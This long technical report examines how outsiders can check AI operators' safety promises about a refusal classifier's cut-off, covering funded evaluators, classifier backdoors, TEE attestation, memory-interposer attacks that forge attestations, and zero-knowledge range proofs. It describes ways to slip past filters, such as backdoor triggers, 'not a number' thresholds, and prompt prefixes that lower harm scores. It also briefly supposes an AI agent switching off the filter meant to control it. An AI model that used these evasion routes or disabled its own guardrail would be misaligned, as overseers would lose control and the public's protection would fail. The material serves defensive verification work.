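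These programmes are too new to have much of a record. Apollo's four months will run into 2027, and Transluce plans a broader assessment early that year. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 that is meant to cover evaluators' funding, access and independence. On 24 November, the company's roadmap still listed the proposal as a future goal.

### Keeping both the model and the questions secret

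An auditor who sends test questions to an operator's servers reveals the questions, and an operator who hands over its model risks having it stolen. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked on audits that avoid both problems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying claims about AI, reports that Koen van der Veen of OpenMined presented a design that keeps developers' models and auditors' questions private.

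In the running example, this kind of audit could work as follows:

1. The operator and the auditor both inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The operator loads its encrypted chatbot and classifier into a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor. The auditor loads encrypted questions.
3. The program sends the questions to the system and grades the replies.
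4. It releases only the agreed result, such as "the system answered nine or fewer of 311 questions", together with a hash of the model and the classifier.

The operator never learns the questions, so the auditor can reuse them next year. OpenMined has tested its PySyft software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA processors with this kind of isolation. Brundage and colleagues note that the tests involved only small systems that were not in public use.

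The operator could still load a stricter system than the one its customers use. To rule that out, somebody has to check that the hash in the result matches the system that handles real requests. The secrecy also makes grading harder, because if nobody can read the replies, a program has to grade them and people can't correct its errors. The parties could let the auditor read a few replies, but each one would reveal something about the model.

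### Payment, timing, scope and missing records

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If Accenture's evaluators found that Anthropic had broken a promise, publishing the finding could hurt their employer's business. In an open letter, some evaluators objected to such ties and argued that an embedded evaluator should do no other major business with the company it examines.

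Non-profits avoid part of this problem. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its work with developers, though they give it access and free use of their models. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access and may fear losing it. The only clear evidence on this point is encouraging, as Anthropic gave METR more access than before five months after METR's unfavourable opinion. But this is one case, and METR had criticised the reasoning in a report rather than exposed a broken promise.

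A better solution would be to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested creating a common industry fund for evaluators and randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers. Brundage and colleagues would require funding from a source other than the audited company at AAL-3 and above. In September, however, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

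Audits also go out of date. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) expected the company to update the public text to match the later version, and promised a new review if the update contained changes that materially affected its opinions. Repeating the review is workable for a document that changes every few weeks, but an engineer can change a cut-off in seconds. The auditor should therefore state the conditions under which an opinion about t holds, including the classifier's hash and the products covered, and the opinion should lapse when any of them changes. An automatic alert to the auditor whenever somebody edits the setting would be easy to add, but would be reliable only if the operator couldn't switch it off.

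Companies can also keep awkward matters out of an audit's scope. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. Some limits are reasonable, because auditors have limited time and companies have real secrets, and readers can allow for these limits if the auditor publishes them. Transluce will report which of its requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. For a safety bound, the auditor should at least list every route by which a request can reach the model and say which ones the audit covered. Anthropic's filters were off for contractors for eleven months, and an audit of its public products during that time could have found nothing wrong with them.

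Selective disclosure is harder to detect because every record the operator hands over may be genuine. Auditors can look for missing records. If the billing department counted 40.0 million requests in a month and the classifier logged only 39.6 million, the operator has to explain the other 400,000. Brundage and colleagues also suggest random sampling of logs, rewards for whistleblowers, and a rule that auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without good reason.

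Employees often know where the gaps are, but they have to feel safe talking about them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the three said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

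An auditor can also have too many records to read. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement than human researchers. A search for scores above 0.7 is simple enough to automate reliably, which is another advantage of a precise numeric promise.

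### Backdoors in the weights

An auditor who also gets the classifier's weights could still miss a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the classifier misjudge any request carrying a secret signal. A supplier or a rogue employee could plant one that gives every such request a score of 0.1. The operator would keep t at 0.62 and pass the audit, but anyone who could produce the signal could get past the filter.

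In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any method that finishes in a realistic time. They gave two ways to build such backdoors, which differ in what the auditor can see.

The simpler method works on any model but hides the backdoor only from an auditor who can't see the weights. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, hidden in details such as small variations in wording. If it does, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants; otherwise it behaves exactly as it did before. An auditor who can only send requests would have to forge a signature to see any difference. An auditor with the weights might notice the extra component.

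The other construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to methods that learn from "random features", which transform each input using a large set of random numbers and then fit a simple model to the results. The attacker uses the prescribed method and data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. To tell these apart from ordinary random numbers, an auditor would have to solve a problem about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

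Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no general method can detect every backdoor in a classifier. Some backdoors may still be detectable. Their proof for an auditor who has the weights covers specific learning methods, and companies generally train large language models and the classifiers built on them in other ways. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) suggests that the result also may not cover backdoors that an attacker plants by tampering with training data.

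The attacker in the second construction needs to control the random numbers, which suggests a defence. The operator could freeze its training code and data, take its random numbers from a public source that nobody can predict, and let an auditor repeat the training. Repeating the training would be extremely expensive for a large chatbot but could be affordable for a small classifier.

Goldwasser and other colleagues also showed, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being found. The simplest case is a model whose correct answers follow a linear formula f, for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). To get the answer for x, a user can pick a random r, ask the model about x + r and about r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each input is random on its own, so neither carries the attacker's signal. The method requires correct answers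 with this kind of mathematical structure, and no known formula of this kind determines whether a text is harmful.

An auditor of a safety classifier can still look for a backdoor's effects. A dangerous request that used the signal would be in the logs with a score of 0.1. People who read a random sample of the requests that got through, or scored them with an unrelated classifier, could spot plainly dangerous requests that the original classifier had scored very low. They would probably miss a backdoor that somebody used only once or twice.

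## Hardware attestation of the code that handles a request

An auditor who reads the live cut-off one day has to rely on the operator's records for other days, and the public has to rely on the auditor. Hardware attestation can give users evidence with every reply. A processor signs a statement about which program produced the reply, and the user's own software checks the signature.

Attestation relies on the trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated area of a processor that OpenMined's audits use. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and keeps out the rest of the machine's software. This is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP leave more room for AI models because they protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.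 Amazon's cloud has its own version, Nitro Enclaves.

### How attestation works

Suppose the operator in the running example wants to show users that its filter checks their requests. It would proceed as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code of the program that handles requests. Anyone can build the program from this code and compute its hash.
2. The operator loads the program into a TEE. The hardware hashes the program as it loads, and this hash is called the measurement.
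3. The program receives a request and scores it with the classifier. It then either blocks the request or passes it to the chatbot and collects the reply.
4. The program hashes the request and the reply together. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and this second hash, using a key that is supposed never to leave it.
5. The user's software checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches the published code, and that the second hash matches the request and the reply.

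Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, write this as

r = f(x, s)

where f is the public program, x is the request, s is a secret that the operator loads, and r is the reply. The signed document contains Hash(f) and Hash(x, r), but nothing about s.

The measurement would change if the operator ran a different program, and the second hash would not match if the operator altered the reply afterwards. The user can trust the second hash because the public code shows that f computes it from the real request and reply. An operator could still answer a repeated question with an old reply and its old attestation, so the user's software should add a fresh random number to each request.

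The comparison in step 5 also requires the program to compile to the same file every time. Many programs don't, because the result varies with the tools and settings on the machine that builds them. The operator therefore has to publish build instructions precise enough for an outsider to produce an identical file.

### Loading a secret cut-off

Because the measurement doesn't cover s, the operator can load the threshold t as a secret and let the public code check it. When the program starts, it receives t and the classifier from the operator through an encrypted channel. The program stops if t is above 0.7, or if the classifier's hash differs from the one the operator published in January. Otherwise it handles requests and blocks any that the classifier scores at t or higher.

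A user who receives a reply with a valid attestation knows that t was at most 0.7, since the program would otherwise have stopped before replying. The user doesn't learn that t is 0.62, and the operator can later raise it to 0.69 without telling anyone or breaking its promise. The program must not add a plain hash of t to the attestation, because t has so few possible values that anyone could hash each one and find the match.

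Small mistakes in the public code can undo the guarantee. Most programming languages have a value called "not a number", which represents the result of an impossible calculation, and ordinary greater-than and less-than comparisons with it are always false. If the code stops the program only when t is greater than 0.7, an operator can load "not a number" as t and the program will keep running. The filter, which blocks replies that score t or higher, will then block nothing, and every reply will still carry a valid attestation. The code can prevent this by letting the program continue only if t is between 0 and 0.7.

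Jin and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their system, where the secret is a developer's entire AI agent. An agent that could run commands inside the TEE might switch off the filter meant to control it. They suggest letting developers load only text, such as prompts, that can't run as code. A number is safer still, but the classifier's file is riskier, because some file formats for model weights can contain code that runs when a program opens the file.

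The user's software also has to be independent of the operator. If the operator's app sends the request, the app could first add a line such as "The following is a passage from a novel", which might lower the harm score. The attestation would be valid for the altered request. Only software with access to what the user typed could detect the change.

A deeper problem is that an attestation covers only the reply it comes with. A refusal floor is meant to protect the public from people who send dangerous requests, and someone who gets a dangerous answer through an unfiltered route won't complain that the attestation is missing. Others have to look for missing attestations, for example testers who use ordinary accounts to check every route they can reach.

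Routine checks would still help against accidents. While Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for contractors, nobody outside could see the change. If only the filter program had been able to issue attestations, and the contractors' software had rejected replies without one, that software would have stopped working on the first day.

### Binding a test result to the model that answers

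OpenMined's audits leave open whether the tested model is the one that customers use. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to check this. Their protocol has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the TEE, the TEE makes a compressed version and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. The provider can skip this step for a small model.
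2. **Audit.** The provider and the auditor check the TEE's attestation, then send it the encrypted model, test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and releases a single overall result. It signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and publishes the statement in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can quietly edit.
3. **Use.** Another TEE loads the model for customers and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

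A user who receives a dangerous answer can show a regulator the attestation as evidence that the audited model produced the answer, and the operator would find this hard to deny.

In the running example, a regulator could use this protocol for the 311-question test and attach the result, "nine or fewer answered", to every later reply. The hash would have to cover both the classifier and the chatbot. The result also depends on the cut-off t, which the operator wants to keep adjusting, so the regulator could run the test with t at 0.7, the loosest setting the promise allows. Any lower cut-off blocks the same requests and possibly more, so a pass at 0.7 would hold for every permitted setting as long as the rest of the system stayed the same.

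Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, which lack the GPUs that normally run large models. They used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table gives their costs per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
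| Ordinary processor, with TEE | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, without TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, without TEE | $0.12 | 202 |

Schnabl and colleagues describe their prototype as costing 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. By their own prices, however, that is the ratio between the two set-ups without a TEE. The TEE multiplied the cost by another 2.2, mainly because it needed a larger machine, so the full prototype cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. It would also take almost three minutes to write a 300-token reply. They expect that a version on GPUs with TEE support could bring the overhead down to about five times, but they did not build one.

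Compression also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 58.9% to 51.4%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to chatbots, the compressed and uncompressed versions gave toxic replies in 2.4% and 2.6% of cases. These similar rates are too little evidence to conclude that compression leaves refusals unchanged. The statement from the preparation step proves that one model came from the other, but a regulator would still have to test whether they refuse the same requests.

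### Proving that a filter ran

Jin and colleagues wanted people who use a stranger's AI agent to be able to confirm that a particular public "guardrail", a filter on what the agent says or does, had checked its reply. They attest the guardrail without requiring an audit of the model behind it, and the developer's agent stays secret. They deployed an agent as a bot on the messaging service Telegram, where any user could ask it for an attestation in the chat.

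Running the agent and its guardrails in a Nitro Enclave slowed them modestly, by 25% to 38%. Producing an attestation took about another 100 milliseconds, and users could verify one in 5 milliseconds. Renting the larger machine cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but this was still only about 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent. Jin and colleagues also simulated cheating by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation or the text of the reply, and the checks caught all 210 attempts.

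The guardrail itself was much less reliable. For harmful content, Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a public safety classifier, which caught only 54% of the unsafe items from ToxicChat. Of the items it flagged, 41% were safe. An agent could therefore attach a valid attestation to a harmful reply that the guardrail had missed. Jin and colleagues warn that developers should not advertise proof that a guardrail ran as if it were proof of safety.

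A dishonest developer can also exploit access to the guardrail's code, which has to be public in this design so that users can check the measurement against it. In Jin and colleagues' example, the developer of a financial news agent could try many versions of a piece of false advice on a private copy of the guardrail until one passed, then have the agent give that version to users with a valid attestation.

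In the running example, the operator can keep the classifier secret and publish only its hash. Outsiders then have no copy to practise attacks on, though the operator still does. Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept attestations only for guardrails that researchers have tested widely. That would exclude the worst guardrails, but many attackers will study a guardrail that everyone uses.

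In the prototype, the models ran outside the TEE. The program in the TEE sent each message to a commercial service, which ran Llama Guard and returned a verdict. The attestation showed that the program had requested a verdict and acted on it, but the user had to trust the service to run the right classifier. An operator that makes a promise about its cut-off should run the classifier inside the TEE, because the cut-off means little if an outside service can swap the classifier.

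### Recording what an agent does

An agent that uses tools can cause harm without writing anything objectionable, for instance by emailing a patient's records to a marketing company. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a system that checks and records each action. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up.

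KNOX first turns the user's request into a policy, which lists the expected tool calls in order, the operating system functions that those tools may use, and any privacy laws that apply. A monitor inside the TEE compares every action the agent proposes with this policy and blocks any that don't fit. It records each decision, including the blocked actions, in a chain:

c_i = Hash(c_(i−1), i, m_i)

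Here m_i is the hash of record number i, and c_i depends on that record and all the earlier ones. If the operator deleted or reordered a record, the final value of the chain would change. The hardware signs that final value once, together with a hash of the record's overall structure, and the signature covers the whole run.

Duddu and colleagues ran KNOX on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that has its own TEE. KNOX's checks and records added less than 1% to the running time, and the hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds. These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, which was below 7% in other benchmarks they cite. Even combined, these overheads are well below the 25% to 38% that Jin and colleagues measured on Nitro, where encryption and network proxies inside the TEE slowed the program down.

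The KNOX tests used 400 scenarios and simulated tools that returned placeholder results. KNOX blocked every tool call that departed from the policy. It was less reliable on privacy law, where another language model has to judge whether sending the information is legal. That model blocked all the illegal disclosures by two of the three agents but only 81.8% of those by the third, which used Google's Gemma 3. A regulator reading the signed record would see the illegal disclosures it missed marked as permitted.

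In the running example, a similar record could contain each request's score and the filter's decision, and an auditor could confirm that the filter blocked every request scoring 0.7 or more. Duddu and colleagues suggest that KNOX could also handle ordinary chatbots, with a judge that assesses requests and replies.

The KNOX paper assumes that the server's operating system may be hostile, but it excludes attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine. It states that KNOX's guarantees will apply once manufacturers have built defences against recent attacks on memory hardware.

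### When the operator owns the machine

Manufacturers developed server TEEs mainly for cloud customers, who want protection from the cloud provider's software and administrators but rely on the provider to keep intruders away from the hardware. With a public safety bound, the operator is the party that might cheat, and it may own the data centre and control physical access to the hardware.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit this gap: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and the motherboard. An interposer can observe data travelling between the processor and memory, and some can also interfere with it. The data is encrypted, but on current servers the same data written to the same place is always encrypted the same way. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats, and can gradually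 work out what some of the encrypted values mean.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) calls this kind of encryption a step back from Intel's earlier design for personal computers. Intel adopted it so that TEEs could protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. This change made room for large AI models, but it also made the attacks possible.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Generation of memory | What the researchers achieved |
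|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Read and changed data protected by Intel SGX |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Extracted a signing key and forged SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Forged SGX and TDX attestations, and passed NVIDIA's check without using a TEE |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack, which KU Leuven says needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. The WireTap researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with a stolen key could pose as genuine SGX hardware while reading the user's data. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, an attacker can build the WireTap device from second-hand electronics. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

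TEE.fail extended WireTap to current servers. Chuang and colleagues recovered the signing key from a fully updated Intel machine with Intel's highest trust status by watching its memory while it signed a single attestation. With the key, they could sign any statement on any computer. As Schneier points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack also requires control of the operating system, which an intruder would have to gain but an operator already has.

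Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's attestation without breaking the GPU. A verifier checks one attestation for the main processor and another for the GPU, and relies on the first to show that both are in the same computer. By forging the first, they could present a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language model application with no TEE protection, and it passed the check. On AMD's newest processors, they demonstrated a narrower attack, extracting a key that belonged to a program running inside the TEE.

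This would let the operator in the running example cheat at little expense. It could buy one server, extract the key privately, and then sign attestations that t is at most 0.7 while running its real servers with t at 0.9. It would not need to tamper with those servers, so an inspector who opened them would find no interposer.

Attestation makes breaches riskier even for an operator that owns its machines and could forge the attestation. Without attestation, one engineer can raise t and later call it a mistake. Forging it takes several skilled people, any of whom could report the fraud, and a court would probably treat such an obvious fraud far more harshly than a wrong setting. How much riskier a breach becomes depends on whether employees would take part and keep quiet.

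### What the manufacturers say

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the problem on existing products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, and repeats Intel's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states the same position for SEV-SNP. According to Chutes, a company that offers confidential GPU computing, NVIDIA also treats physical taps on the connections between its GPUs as out of scope.

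This position is reasonable for the products' intended customers, since a cloud provider has strong reasons not to let anyone attach devices to its servers. But a promise backed only by an operator's own hardware depends on an assumption that the manufacturers explicitly decline to support.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption on current processors with a software update, so these machines will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. Researchers have also found ways to attack TEEs with software alone, but manufacturers can usually fix those flaws with updates. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering.

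### Hosting by someone else

The most practical defence is to put the machine where the operator can't reach it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, compares the main cloud providers and describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to get an interposer past all these controls, install it on a running server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know.

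The user also needs evidence that the machine is really in such a building, which an ordinary attestation doesn't provide. The three largest cloud providers differ on this, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*:

| Provider | Does the attestation show that the machine is in the provider's cloud? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro) | Yes, because Amazon signs the attestation itself | The user has to trust Amazon completely |
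| Microsoft (Azure) | Yes, through a separate Microsoft certificate | The hardware measures a layer of Microsoft's software that users can't match to its published source |
| Google | Not for its ordinary confidential virtual machines | Somebody with a suitable Intel server could run Google's published firmware at home and produce a matching attestation |

Google's more restricted service, Confidential Space, does provide a signed statement, and Google was reportedly working on a fix for its ordinary machines. According to the post, Nitro lacks the kind of memory encryption that Intel and AMD use, whereas Schnabl and colleagues counted memory encryption among the protections in their Nitro prototype. The disagreement matters more if the attacker works for Amazon than if the attacker is an AI company renting Amazon's machines.

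Two newer schemes would extend such statements to other hosts. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the company that controls a server signs a statement naming that particular processor. In Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a processor is in a given provider's building. When the post appeared, Intel had not released the tools for its scheme, and Proof of Cloud had no searchable public register.

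Third-party hosting works only if the host is independent. Google develops Gemini and runs its own data centres, so its statement that it holds the machine running Gemini would not reassure anyone who doubted Google. An independent host can still collude with an operator, which may be one of its largest customers. A government can also order a host to cooperate in secret. That mainly threatens the secrecy of the weights and users' conversations, but it gives operators a reason to hesitate before moving their models to a third-party host.

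### Sealed machines, several vendors and revoked keys

An operator that insists on using its own building could keep the server in a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows whether anyone has opened it. Banks already use small devices that erase their keys when someone breaks into them. Sealing one machine doesn't help if the operator can extract a key from another and sign with that. Verifiers would have to accept signatures only from listed processors that an inspector had sealed before the operator had access to them. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists for processors in secure locations.

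Sealing is more realistic for a filter than for a whole AI service. Technicians regularly replace failed parts in large GPU servers, and every repair would break the seal. For a small service, the program that checks t and runs the classifier might need only one or two machines.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that users can choose which attestation to trust. If a user requires matching attestations from all of them, a forger has to defeat every one. But every additional TEE holds a copy of the secrets, and a single broken one can leak them. This trade-off is favourable for a cut-off, because t is not very valuable, but much less favourable for a chatbot's weights.

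The TEEs also have to fail independently. TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD, so an operator that owned one machine of each type could attack both with the same equipment. It would be safer to combine one of the operator's machines with one in somebody else's cloud.

Manufacturers can revoke a key once they learn that someone has extracted it. NVIDIA runs a service that lets verifiers check the status of its certificates, and with Intel's planned endorsements, resetting a processor would give it a new identity and invalidate statements about the old one. But revocation can be slow; in 2022, according to Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable platforms kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws. Revocation also depends on someone discovering the extraction, and an operator that extracted a key from its own server would have a strong motive to hide it.

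Better hardware is a long way off. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. Research on the signing chip alone will take four years.

### How large a model the hardware can protect

In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described trusted execution environments as unable to span several GPUs. One H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with roughly 70 billion parameters at one byte each, but the largest models need many GPUs.

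That limit has since changed. Intel (2026) lists attestation for single and multiple GPUs on the H100 and the newer B200. NVIDIA's release notes describe the simpler mode, in which each protected virtual machine has one GPU. Chutes describes another mode for the H100's generation, in which all eight GPUs in a server belong to one protected virtual machine. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which could hold a model with about 500 billion parameters at one byte each and leave some room for its working data.

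In the eight-GPU mode, data travels between the GPUs unencrypted. The server's software cannot read it, so an attacker would need to tap the circuit board, which an operator that owns the machine could do.

A model spread over several servers is harder to attest, because a single unprotected server could alter the reply. Each server has to produce its own attestation, and the programs running on the servers have to check one another and encrypt everything they exchange. The verifier therefore has to trust more code and more machines as the model grows.

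Outsiders also know relatively little about how NVIDIA's protections work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from scattered documents. Only the driver module in the operating system's kernel was open source, and the paper could offer only informed guesses about the parts it couldn't test. The security problems it found were reported to NVIDIA.

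The size limit matters less for a promise about a filter. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters and fits on one GPU, so our operator could run the filter in a TEE and leave the chatbot on ordinary servers. The attestation would then show that a request had passed the filter before the program forwarded it, but not which model answered or whether the chatbot's servers also accepted requests from elsewhere.

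## Proving that a secret setting lies within a public limit

Hardware attestation requires the public to trust a chip. An operator can instead prove a fact about a secret number with mathematics alone. In the running example, it would publish a cryptographic commitment to t, then a proof that the committed number is at most 0.7.

A plain hash of the cut-off t would reveal it, since anyone could hash all 101 possible values from 0.00 to 1.00 and compare. Hashing t together with a long random number hides it, but proving anything about the hidden number is then slow. In *Bulletproofs*, Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017) took 19 seconds to prove that they knew the input behind a SHA-256 hash. With a kind of commitment better suited to such proofs, they took 4 milliseconds to prove that a hidden number lay between 0 and 255.

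### The Pedersen commitment

The convenient kind is the Pedersen commitment, which Torben Pedersen published in 1991. The operator picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = g^t × h^r

where g and h are fixed public numbers. To open the commitment later, the operator reveals t and r, and anyone can recalculate C. The commitment is hiding if C reveals nothing about t, and binding if the operator can't open C with a different t.

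Small numbers show how this works. Suppose cut-offs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the public limit is 7 and the secret t is 5. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing each result by 23 and keeping only the remainder. Let g be 2 and h be 3. Both have order 11, meaning that their powers repeat after 11 steps, so adding 11 to an exponent changes nothing. If r is 4, then

C = 2^5 × 3^4 = 32 × 81 = 2,592, which leaves 16

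and the operator publishes 16.

An outsider who sees 16 learns nothing about t, because each cut-off from 0 to 10 gives 16 for exactly one value of r. For example, t = 0 with r = 6 gives 16, and so does t = 8 with r = 5. If the operator chose r at random, all 11 cut-offs remain equally likely, however much computing power the outsider has.

The same fact means the toy version does not bind the operator, who could commit to 5 today and open the commitment as 8 tomorrow. To calculate the alternative r, the operator only needs to find that 3 = 2^8 modulo 23, which links h to g. With 11 exponents to try, this takes a minute by hand.

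Real systems prevent this by using larger groups, where a group is the set of values that g can produce. They usually work with points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders, and their groups have around 10^76 members. Finding the exponent that links h to g is a discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to solve at that size on an ordinary computer. The operator must not choose h, because it could pick a power of g and remember the exponent. A public formula can generate h from a hash instead.

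A large enough quantum computer could find the exponent. Its owner could then forge openings, but old commitments would still hide their numbers.

### Proving that t is at most 7

The verifier starts with two public numbers, the limit 7 and the commitment 16, and divides g^7 by C. Modulo 23, g^7 is 13, and dividing by 16 is the same as multiplying by 13, because 16 × 13 = 208 leaves 1. So

g^7 / C = 13 × 13 = 169, which leaves 8

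Division subtracts exponents, so 8 is a commitment to 7 − t, which is 2. The verifier has calculated this commitment without learning t or the difference. If the operator can show that the committed number is not negative, t must be at most 7.

Exponents repeat every 11 steps, so a negative exponent is equivalent to a positive one. If t were 8, then 7 − t would be −1, which is the same exponent as 10. The operator therefore proves that 7 − t lies in a short range, here 0 to 3, which excludes 10.

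In binary, 2 is "10", or one two and no ones. The operator commits to each bit separately, with random numbers 2 and 3:

B₁ = g^1 × h^2 = 18

B₀ = g^0 × h^3 = 27, which leaves 4

The verifier checks that B₁² × B₀ = 18² × 4 = 1,296 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, matching the commitment calculated earlier. The operator chose the random numbers to make this work. The check links the two committed values to 7 − t, but an operator with t = 8 could still cheat by putting a 5 where B₁ should contain a bit, since 2 × 5 = 10, which is equivalent to 7 − 8 = −1 modulo 11. The operator must therefore also prove that each commitment contains 0 or 1, without revealing which.

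If B₀ contains 0, it is simply a power of h, and the operator knows the exponent s, which is 3. If it contains 1, then B₀/g is a power of h that the operator knows. A method by Claus Schnorr lets someone prove knowledge of an exponent without disclosing it:

1. The operator picks a random number w, say 6, and sends a = h^6, which is 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge e, say 2.
3. The operator sends z = w + e × s = 6 + 2 × 3 = 12, which is equivalent to 1.
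4. The verifier checks that h^z equals a × B₀^e. Both sides come to 3.

The random w masks s in the operator's reply. An operator that didn't know s could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 11 here and close to zero in a group of the size used in practice.

Anyone who knows the challenge beforehand can fake the exchange by choosing z first and working backwards to a. The exchange therefore reveals nothing about s, because an outsider could have produced an identical-looking record without knowing it. This kind of faking also makes an either-or proof possible. The operator fakes the proof for the false alternative, using a challenge it chose beforehand, and gives a real proof for the true one. The verifier requires the two challenges to add up to the one it sent, so the operator can fake at most one of the proofs.

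In a zero-knowledge proof, an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, a dishonest prover has a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

The range used in the proof determines how much it reveals about t. Proving that 7 − t lies between 0 and 3 also reveals that t is at least 4. With three bits, the proof would show that 7 − t lies between 0 and 7, which reveals only that t is between 0 and 7. Four bits would cover all 11 possible exponents and prove nothing, which is another reason to use a huge group.

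For the real promise, the operator can count in hundredths, so that t is 62 and the limit is 70. It proves that both t and 70 − t lie between 0 and 255. The proof about t is needed because a slightly negative number is indistinguishable from an enormous one in this arithmetic, so software might read a negative t as an enormous cut-off that blocks nothing.

### Range proofs in practice

Proving each bit separately produces long proofs. Bulletproofs, the method of Bünz and colleagues, puts all the bits into one commitment. The prover makes a list of the bits and a second list in which each entry is one lower. The prover then shows that multiplying the lists entry by entry gives only zeros, which is possible only if every entry in the first list is 0 or 1. The prover also shows that the bits, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on, add up to the hidden number. To keep the proof short, the prover repeatedly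 folds the lists to half their length, and each fold adds two elements to the proof. Doubling the number of bits requires one more fold, which adds 64 bytes.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) used the same subtraction from a public limit to let one AI agent prove to another that a client's order was below a cap. On a single processor core, an 8-bit Bulletproof was 480 bytes long and took 1.9 milliseconds to produce and 0.42 milliseconds to verify. A bit-by-bit proof was 7.1 kilobytes long and took about 190 milliseconds to produce and about the same to verify, but Gopalakrishna wrote that version in Python, a much slower language. Our operator could combine its two range statements into one 544-byte proof.

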